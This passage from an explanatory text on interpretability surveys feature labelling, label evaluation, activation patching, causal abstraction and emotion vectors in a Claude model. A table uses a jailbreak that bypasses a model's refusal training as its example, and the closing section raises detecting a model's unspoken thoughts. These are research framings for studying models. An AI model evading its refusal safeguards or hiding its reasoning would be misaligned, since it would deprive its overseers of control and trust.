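where p is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, r is the recall and f is the rate of false alarms. Recall and false alarms don't depend on the sample in this example, but precision does:

| | Balanced sample (2,000 tokens) | Ordinary text (1,000,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens that the label predicts | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| False alarms | 20 of 1,000 | 19,980 of 999,000 |
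| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 98% | 4% |
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.19 |

How much this matters depends on what someone infers from the label. If they conclude that the text fits the label because the feature is active, they will be right 90% of the time. The reverse inference, that the feature is active because the text fits the label, will be right only about 4% of the time.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might be active only at "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues calculated their score from ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The mistake can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 1 text in 1,000 does, the chance is about 0.5%.

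Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for this kind of weakness. In their example, a neuron that is active on pictures of pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is only 0.5. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. A measure that combines the two, such as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), gives a perfect score only to "pet".

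Both tests started from the correct label for a neuron and the list of inputs that fit that label. One test deleted a random half of the list to simulate a label that was too narrow, and the other doubled the list with random inputs to simulate one that was too broad. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on idealised ones.

Only five measures clearly passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. When the label became too broad, recall never fell. Correlation fell for 99.9% of real neurons when the sample was random, but for only 60% when half of the sample was top examples. Plain accuracy failed both tests because it mostly reflects the many inputs with no activity. In the example above, a label that never predicted activity would be 99.9% accurate.

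Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as a minimum requirement. Even a good measure can mislead if all the test texts come from one narrow collection, as neuron 221 shows.

### Testing labels on new text

A tester can measure a label's precision by writing texts that fit it, without waiting for rare cases to turn up. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 of the neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. To find activity the label had missed, the researchers searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the tokens fit the label.

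Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". The labels were still informative, with an average F1 of 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. But among these 300 neurons, labels with higher GPT-4 scores did not have higher F1.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as their labels suggested. If some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, choosing the tense of a verb and naming capitals. On most of them, replacing the values of neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as replacing those of random neurons, although neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect. Neurons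 chosen because their measured activity matched the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the model storing this information elsewhere does not fully explain the poor result.

A test on new text can also be done without using the label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 short texts that activated an SAE feature and asked for ten more like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Sensitivity is close to the precision a label would have if it described the examples perfectly.

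They sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about a million features, and kept the 2,061 that were common enough and still active on shortened examples. Most of these were fairly sensitive. But of the 1,347 whose labels had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those to at most a fifth. So a label can describe a feature's examples well even when the feature fails to respond to other texts that fit the label equally well.

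To check that the new texts were suitable, people compared some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's original examples. They rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples they hadn't yet seen. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, as one would expect if larger SAEs split and absorb concepts more. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the request for new texts, the texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

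### Looking for counterexamples

These tests sample texts that fit the label or the examples. Texts that distinguish the label from its closest competing descriptions are often more informative. For feature 331, "not only good" contains "not" but no reversal, while "hardly good" expresses a reversal with a different word. The disjunction problem is a reason to test such cases, because ordinary examples may fit both descriptions.

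*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a procedure for testing features that seem to detect reasoning. A language model proposes a pattern of words or structure that the feature might be detecting instead. It then writes texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases the feature's top examples while preserving their reasoning. Suppose the proposed pattern is the word "therefore". If the feature responds to "therefore" in a recipe and stops responding to a proof once the word is removed, "reasoning" is the wrong label.

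A search for counterexamples can refute a label, but finding none supports the label only to the extent that the search was thorough. Bills and colleagues also used counterexamples to improve labels. They asked GPT-4 to suggest possible counterexamples and revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them, which raised the scores.

Some labels are too vague to refute. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues. They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, and whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. They suggest that labels might be better written in a programming language. A less drastic remedy would be to publish each label with a list of borderline cases and say which ones it covers.

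### What turns a feature on and what it does

A label can describe exactly when a neuron is active without describing what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences.

An SAE feature has an encoder direction e, which determines when the feature is active, and a separate decoder direction d, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses these directions to describe a feature in two ways without any example texts. Multiplying e by the list of numbers that represents each input token shows which tokens tend to turn the feature on. Multiplying d by the weights that the model uses to score each possible next token shows which tokens the feature makes more likely.

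The words that activate a feature can differ from the words it makes more likely. For example, a feature might activate on "not" and make "bad" more likely, so neither word alone would fully describe it.

Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in how the model represents them, and if the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features had coherent input lists, but almost none did after the first third of the layers. The share of features with coherent output lists was very low in the early layers and rose to over 50% in the last. The percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the trends were similar with other thresholds. In two Gemma-2 models, only about a quarter of features had coherent output lists.

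To test the output lists, Liu and Deng set features to zero and measured the change in the score of each feature's top output token. They compared each feature that had a coherent list with one that didn't, taken from the same layer and active at the same position. The feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This confirms that the lists predict effects on particular tokens, but it doesn't show that features without coherent lists are unimportant, because they may affect later layers in ways that a list of tokens wouldn't show.

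Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, explain why a list of words may not describe a feature's effects. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the text contains. In one of their tasks, the model sees a string of random words followed by another word, and has to repeat that word when the string appears again. A feature that helps with copying should favour "enlarged" in one text and a different word in another.

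They removed each feature in many contexts and compared how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few features in Gemma-2-2B had the same pattern of effects every time. Value-like features more often had effects that varied in only a few ways, while the effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. Some of this difference may arise because they found the value-like features by intervening on facts about cities, and the pointer-like ones by looking at which features were active just before a correct answer.

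A feature's effects can be scattered across many tokens and still have a simple description, such as "favours the word to be copied". Feature 331 may be a similar case, since it flipped the polarity of sentences in four languages and must have made different words more likely in each. "Reverses the polarity of the translation" describes these effects better than any list of words, but it doesn't tell us whether the feature is active at negations in general.

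### Putting activations into words

Some methods skip the example texts and have a language model describe an activation directly. Barez and colleagues distinguish Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself, from LatentQA, which uses a fine-tuned model. In Patchscopes, the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another prompt designed to elicit a description of it. For example, the prompt might repeat several words ("cat cat, hello hello") and end with a placeholder, whose activation the experimenter replaces. The model then continues the pattern with a word for what the new activation contains. In LatentQA, researchers fine-tune the model on questions about activations, paired with known answers.

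*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) applies the idea to SAE features by inserting a feature's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tuning the later layers to explain it. The paper reports that this works on features not in the training data and on separately trained SAEs. But a decoder direction describes only what a feature adds, so two features with nearly the same direction, such as the ones for "the" and "whose" in Pythia, may get nearly the same explanation although they are active in different places. If the training explanations came from top examples, the model may also learn to repeat mistakes in those explanations.

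A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. One turns an activation h into a text, and the other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training rewards them for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so it needs no correct descriptions of h. The text takes the place of an SAE's short list of active features.

All these methods amount to very powerful probes, so the describing model may compute some of what it reports instead of reading it from the activations, as an MLP probe can with the colour of an Othello disc.

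A language model can also add details that merely sound right. Suppose the description of the activation for "not good" is "The reviewer is disappointed and regrets paying for a ticket." The disappointment may come from the activation, while the ticket is probably an invention. Several checks could help to separate them:

- Give another model the review without the activation. If it writes the same description, the description may rest on what reviews are usually like, and is no evidence of anything beyond the text.
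- Swap in the activation from a different review, or one from a network with random weights. Details that remain don't come from what the original network learned about "not good".
- Change the activation along a known direction. Moving it away from negation should turn "disappointed" into something like "pleased" and leave unrelated details alone.
- With an autoencoder, delete one claim at a time and reconstruct the activation again. If deleting the ticket makes no difference, the low reconstruction error gives no support to that detail.

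A claim can pass the last check and still be false, because the two models may have developed a code in which "ticket" stands for something else. Atkinson and Feucht mention a similar worry about the labels from Bills and colleagues, who checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring labels. For an autoencoder, one could test for this by paraphrasing the description before reconstructing the activation. If the reconstruction error rises sharply, the information was in the wording rather than the meaning.

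Researchers can also test labeling methods on cases where they know the right answer. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test of SASC, a method that labels units from the short phrases that activate them most. Its developers built artificial units with known meanings, such as one that responds to sarcasm, and SASC identified 88% of them. With heavy noise or a restricted set of phrases, it still identified about 67%. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are too high, because the phrases came from the same dataset as the meanings. To test methods that describe activations, researchers could train a network on a fact, leave that fact out of the prompts, and check whether the description reveals it. But a fact planted this way may be easier to read from the activations than one the network learned in ordinary training.

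## What does changing a feature prove?

A label can match a feature's activity perfectly even if the feature has no effect on what the network does. To find out whether it has an effect, an experimenter has to change the feature and observe the output. If the output changes, the feature can affect it, at least in the altered run. But it may do so in a way that has little to do with how the network normally works.

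### Four ways to change an activation

Suppose h is an activation of the film classifier and v is a direction of length 1 that supposedly stands for negation. Most experiments use one of these interventions:

- Ablation removes something. The experimenter sets part of the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, or removes whatever lies along v, as in amnesic probing.
- Steering adds a multiple of a direction, so that h becomes h + αv. Nguyen and colleagues flipped the polarity of translations in this way.
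- Activation patching copies something from another run. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, such as "not good", and stores an activation. The experimenter then runs it on a base input, such as "good", and puts the stored activation in place of the usual one.
- An interchange intervention is the same operation as patching, but the experimenter also makes the corresponding swap in an algorithm and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

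Ablation and steering test different things. If ablating v makes the classifier label "not good" as positive, its original output depended on something along v. If steering along v makes it label "good" as negative, the later layers can respond to v, but this could be true even if no ordinary review produces activity along v.

A patch is more informative the less it copies. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's activation, copying a whole activation always produces the source's output. Researchers therefore often patch along a single direction:

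new activation = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

This gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The claim that a network has a variable for negation is hard to test until someone states what the variable does. In causal abstraction, the experimenter does this by writing down an algorithm and assigning each of its variables to part of the network. The experimenter then predicts that a swap in the network will have the same effect as the corresponding swap in the algorithm.

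For the film classifier, the algorithm could be y = s(1 − 2n), where s is the score of the sentiment word, n is 1 if the word is negated and 0 otherwise, and a positive y means a positive review. The base is "good", with s = 0.6 and n = 0, and the source is "not bad", with s = −0.6 and n = 1. Both give y = 0.6. If we keep s from the base and take n from the source, the algorithm gives y = −0.6. So if part of the activation holds n, copying only that part from "not bad" into "good" should make the classifier label the review negative.

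This is a demanding test because neither review is negative on its own. If the experimenter had picked a part that held the finished verdict, the swap would have replaced "positive" with "positive" and changed nothing. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The variables need not correspond to separate neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the general version, which uses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the activation h into an equally long list of numbers, φ(h). The experimenter assigns some of these numbers to n, others to s, and leaves the rest unused. To swap n, the experimenter calculates φ(h) for both inputs, copies the numbers for n from the source to the base, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. The algorithm is an abstraction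 of the network if swaps in the two always have matching effects.

In practice, researchers have to find φ. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts with a random rotation and adjusts it so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. DAS therefore searches for directions that produce the desired outputs when patched, which the network may not normally use.

### A patch that creates its own variable

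Suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, b), and the network's output depends only on b. On real data, a is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, while b is always 0. The network therefore doesn't use the concept at this point.

Suppose we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, with (1, 0) as the source and (−1, 0) as the base. The source's component along v is 0.71 and the base's is −0.71, so we add 1.41v to the base, which gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). This raises b from 0 to 1, so the output changes, just as it would if the network had a variable for the concept along v.

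| What the experimenter patches | New activation | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| The direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal direction differs between the two inputs because of a and can affect the output because of b. A successful patch needs both properties. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call a "causally disconnected" and b "dormant", and argue that patching along their sum can create an illusion of interpretability.

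They found an example in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model correctly completes with "Mary". Wang and others had already found that certain components pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later components use this to pick the other name. An MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) between these two groups of components seemed to contribute little.

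Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in this MLP layer that carries the order of the names. They patched between sentences that differ only in this order, so that a successful patch would make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds. A 100% reduction would remove the preference on average.

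The layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues could therefore remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch only the rest. For comparison, they ran DAS on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. There, they defined the connected part of a direction as the part that the three main name-copying components can read.

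| What they patched | MLP layer: fall in preference | MLP layer: answers flipped | Residual stream: fall in preference | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. As in the two-number example, patching one direction has an effect that replacing everything does not. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is not evidence that the layer learned anything about names.

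The same problem affects fact editing. A method called ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", for example. Hase and others found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of the larger GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along a single direction, and that this intervention loses nearly all its effect without its disconnected part. A ROME edit can therefore succeed without showing where the model stored the fact.

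### Is it an illusion?

Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagree with this description. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these are discoveries about how networks spread information over many dimensions. They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, and that a direction can be faithful even if it includes those dimensions.

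Their main argument uses a small network that Makelov and colleagues had introduced. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal. Patching it, which means patching along (0, 0, 1), from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, although the second number is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction faithful and the second illusory.

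Wu and colleagues applied the test for illusions to the faithful direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the test.

However, that result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' expectation that rescaling would make matters worse. But the illusory direction has the same readable part, so it also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one only 20%, so neither version of the test picks out the right direction in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the readable part can point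 in many directions, but a failure there is still only a reason for suspicion.

One could also describe the network in the two-number example as having two variables for the concept, with effects that always cancel. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 sets b to 1, patching along (1, −1)/√2 sets it to −1, and patching both at once leaves it at 0. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible but think it unlikely in real models, because a direction of this kind should exist in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those layers carried signals that cancelled exactly.

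Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and note that they had found accuracies of around 85% in a study of another model. But the effect is substantial for one direction in one layer, even though it seldom changes the answer. GPT-2 started with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in log-odds takes them to roughly 6 to 1. The starting odds matter because a large percentage fall in log-odds can be trivial. If the probability of the right name dropped from 50.5% to 50.25%, for example, the log-odds would fall by about 50%.

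Their criticism of another experiment, which used facts, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Success then supports only the algorithm "return the source's answer", which any network that knows the answer will match. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because it tested the direction on new names and sentence patterns.

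The two sides agree about most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found the order of the names in the residual stream after the same layer, with an accuracy of about 70%, and hardly any sign of it in the MLP layer. Patching a certain direction does change the output, so it is misleading to call that effect an "illusion", but the word is appropriate for the conclusion that the model normally sends the order of the names along that direction.

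### States the network never enters

The activation (0, 1) never occurs on real data, so the later layers' response to it was never part of the network's ordinary behaviour, and training could not have corrected it. Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions stay within the range of activations that inputs can produce, which is true when the experimenter copies a whole activation. But a patch along one direction combines parts of two activations, and the result may fall outside that range.

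Makelov and colleagues observed this in GPT-2. The MLP layer's contribution to the choice between the names normally hardly differs between the two orders, but after the patch it differed strongly and in the opposite direction.

Steering with a large α can have the same problem, because it can push an activation far beyond its usual range. Ablation to zero can do this too. If a neuron's activity normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes the neuron's contribution but also moves its activity well outside that range, while setting it to 5 removes only what distinguishes one input from another.

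Whether it matters that an intervention puts the model in an unusual state depends on the claim. Someone who wants to control a model can use an unusual state as long as the results are good. An unusual state can also strengthen the evidence if the experimenter has predicted in detail how the model should respond, as with the impossible boards for Othello-GPT, because a detailed match is much less likely to happen by accident than a single flipped answer. An experimenter who wants to explain ordinary behaviour can check whether patched activations look like natural ones, and whether replacing the whole component has a similar effect.

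### When the map does the work

Rotations allow some misleading matches, and more flexible maps allow far more. For example, a classifier that handles only four reviews could store "good" as (1, 0), "bad" as (2, 0), "not good" as (3, 0) and "not bad" as (4, 0). Its output layer rounds the first number and looks up the verdict in a table, where 1 and 4 are positive and 2 and 3 are negative. The classifier has no separate record of negation.

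Yet a suitable invertible map can turn these four activations into the (n, s) values (0, 0.6), (0, −0.6), (1, 0.6) and (1, −0.6). If we swap n from "not bad" into "good", we get (1, 0.6), which the map converts back to (3, 0). The verdict is then negative, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also works, so the table perfectly matches y = s(1 − 2n).

A rotation can't do this. If we take n from "not good" and put it into "bad", the algorithm predicts the verdict for "not bad", which is positive. But patching along any direction leaves the first number between 2 and 3, where the verdict is negative.

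Sutter and colleagues prove that this generalises. If there is no limit on how complicated φ can be, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are,
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer,
- in every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it,
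- the network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, and
- the network gives the right answers.

The proof covers swaps that use values some input actually produces, as experiments normally do. The second assumption means that an activation always identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm's variables would be for that input. The third guarantees that the map has an activation for each combination of values that a swap creates. Both assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabularies.

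A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues trained small neural networks as flexible maps and measured their accuracy on new examples. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to determine whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" had the same truth value. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the answers to the two smaller questions are mainly available earlier. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those answers were available. Flexible maps were more than 80% accurate even when the network's weights were random.

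They also tested Pythia language models on the task with the two names, using an algorithm with a variable for the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task, but flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with the smaller ones. For models with random weights, the match was perfect at every size. These results go beyond the theorem, since the smaller models and those with random weights couldn't do the task. The map must have done much of the computation itself, much as a large MLP probe can compute a property that the network hasn't.

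Flexible maps sometimes fail. Accuracy stayed around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first list of numbers and works out everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

Restricting φ to rotations avoids the trivial matches. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along directions or in flat subspaces. A rotation may miss a variable that the network uses but stores in some other way. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons assumes even more. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated φ should be, and note that the older debate about probes never settled the same question.

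A claim of causal abstraction should therefore specify the kind of map allowed. Researchers can also try the same kind of map on a randomised network. If the match is just as good there, the match in the trained network is not evidence of what it learned. A better match in the trained network doesn't prove that the variable is real, but it makes it less likely that the variable is an artefact of the map.

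### What the rest of the network does in response

An intervention can also hide a component's importance. Suppose one component adds 3 to the log-odds of "Mary", and another normally adds nothing but adds 2 when the first is missing. Ablating the first component then lowers the log-odds by only 1 rather than 3. If the second component added the full 3, ablation would seem to show that the first one does nothing.

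Language models do something like this. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly made up for ablated attention heads (components that move information between tokens). The amount of compensation varied from input to input. The earlier study of the two-names task also found backup components that act somewhat like the main name-copying ones.

Experiments on brains face a similar problem. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden change disturbs other circuits downstream, so the immediate effect makes the region's own role look larger than it is. The comparison with language models is imperfect because the finch recovers over time, while a language model compensates within a single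 run and without any learning.

Intervening on several parts together can reveal compensation that intervening on one part alone would miss. In mice preparing a movement, a region at the front of each half of the brain holds activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal afterwards, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to respond. Each side can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other. In a neural network, an experimenter can also ablate one component while holding later ones at their original values. This measures the component's direct contribution, whereas an ordinary ablation measures the net effect, including how later components respond to the change.

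Redundancy is also why patching in one direction isn't enough. In the OR network, patching one input from (1,1) into (0,0) raises the output to 1, but patching it from (0,0) into (1,1) changes nothing. In the AND network, only the second patch changes the output. The first patch tests whether the input is sufficient, and the second tests whether it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both directions, following a 2024 proposal by Heimersheim and Nanda.

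### From causal relevance to causal role

Even a clean intervention shows only that a component affects the behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from knowing what the component does. Suppose that switching on a component in the film classifier changes the score of "good" from 0.6 to −0.6. The component may reverse the sign of the score, or it may subtract 1.2 from it. Both would give the same result for "good", but the score of "bad" would change from −0.6 to 0.6 if the component reverses the sign, and to −1.8 if it subtracts 1.2.

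Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and work out what else should follow from it. The hypothesis should predict which later quantities change, when and by how much, and which stay the same. For instance, if the component reverses sentiment, it shouldn't affect the classifier's record of which film the review is about.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of evidence: associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless a "jailbreak" prompt bypasses its training. The table also includes their point about steering and Hu and colleagues' point about roles.

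| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An activation predicts whether the model refuses | One can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks |
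| Steering along a direction makes refusal more or less likely | The direction is a handle for controlling refusal | The model has a variable for refusal and normally uses it |
| A certain change would have made the model refuse one jailbreak that succeeded | The change would have worked for that prompt | The change would work for other prompts |
| Several interventions have the effects that one proposed role predicts and its rivals don't | The component plays that role on the tested inputs | The component plays the same role elsewhere |

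Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice, which seems too pessimistic for some claims about networks. We can't observe what would have happened to a patient who took a drug if they hadn't taken it, but we can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. The difficulty is deciding which change corresponds to the counterfactual. "What if the model had not registered the negation?" could mean setting a feature to zero, giving it the value it has on "good", or doing either while holding the backup components fixed, and these may give different results.

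### Do attribution scores predict the effects of steering?

Because interventions take a lot of computation, researchers want to use attribution scores to predict which internal features matter. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences from film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 features. They trained a linear probe and a small MLP probe to predict each sentence's sentiment from the SAE features, then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions.

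They then steered GPT-2 along 116 features, one at a time, at the last token of each sentence. They measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If the scores were faithful to GPT-2, features with large scores should have large effects, and positive scores should go with a shift towards "wonderful". These are the rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 none:

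| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, MLP probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP predicted the size of the effects of steering moderately well, but neither of its correlations for direction was statistically distinguishable from zero. On the MLP probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed far more with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects of steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for an intervention.

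The way the SHAP scores were averaged may explain much of their failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the test sentences and in a reference sample. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference should be close to zero, and its sign depends mostly on chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.28 in the test sentences and 0.30 in the reference sample. Its average score is −0.04, even though more activity always raises the probe's output. This would explain why the weight alone predicts direction much better.

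Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. When Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features that were active in a sentence, that sentence's own SHAP scores correlated slightly positively with the direction of the effects (0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the MLP probe), while the averaged scores correlated negatively. The positive correlations are still too weak for a sentence's scores to replace an intervention.

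Part of the mismatch may also be because SHAP explained the probe's prediction, while steering measured GPT-2's choice of words. A score can correctly describe a feature's effect on the probe and still fail to predict its effect on GPT-2 if GPT-2's later layers don't use the feature as the probe does. The results for size are also fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the linear-probe test with random samples of 20 features instead of all 116, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

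## What is shown when an emotion or unspoken thought is found in a model?

The claim that feature 331 detects negation is about how the Gemma model handles one piece of grammar. If researchers report that a model is desperate, or that it is thinking something it doesn't say, people may infer feelings, intentions or a hidden plan. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published attributions of both emotions and unspoken thoughts. They found directions and intervened on them, much as in the negation experiments, so the same questions apply.

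### Building a vector for "desperate"

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) starts with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

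The researchers ran the stories through the same model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story on, mostly at a layer about two thirds of the way through. The vector for an emotion is the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. Because topic and style can also affect the readings, they then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

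Nguyen and colleagues also built their negation direction from averages, but their paired sentences differed only in negation. Stories about desperate people differ from other stories in what the characters tend to do as well as in how they feel. In one published sample, a man keeps approaching a woman even though a lawyer has warned him that he will be arrested. In another, a man who can't pay his rent takes his belongings to a pawn shop. The vector built from these stories may therefore partly represent rash behaviour, just as a vector for stripes may partly represent grass.

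### Emotional words and emotional situations

To rule out that the vectors only detect emotional vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues used a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. One version gave the dose as 1,000 mg and the other as 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. The versions differ by only one digit and contain no frightening words, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The difference was clearest at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

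The meaning of an emotion reading depends on the layer where it is measured. At the emotion word, early layers gave similar readings for "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version had dropped to near zero. Someone who measured only an early layer would mostly be detecting the word, whether or not it was negated.

The vectors seem to track the emotion that is relevant to the text being processed or about to be written, whoever it belongs to. In eight prompts, the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would express, as when somebody cheerfully reports ignoring chest pains. Readings at the colon before the reply hardly correlated with those at the end of the user's message (0.11). They correlated more strongly with the readings during the reply (0.87) than those from the user's message did (0.59). When the researchers built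 new vectors from dialogues, the current speaker's emotion had nearly the same direction whether the speaker was the human, the AI assistant or somebody called "Person 1".

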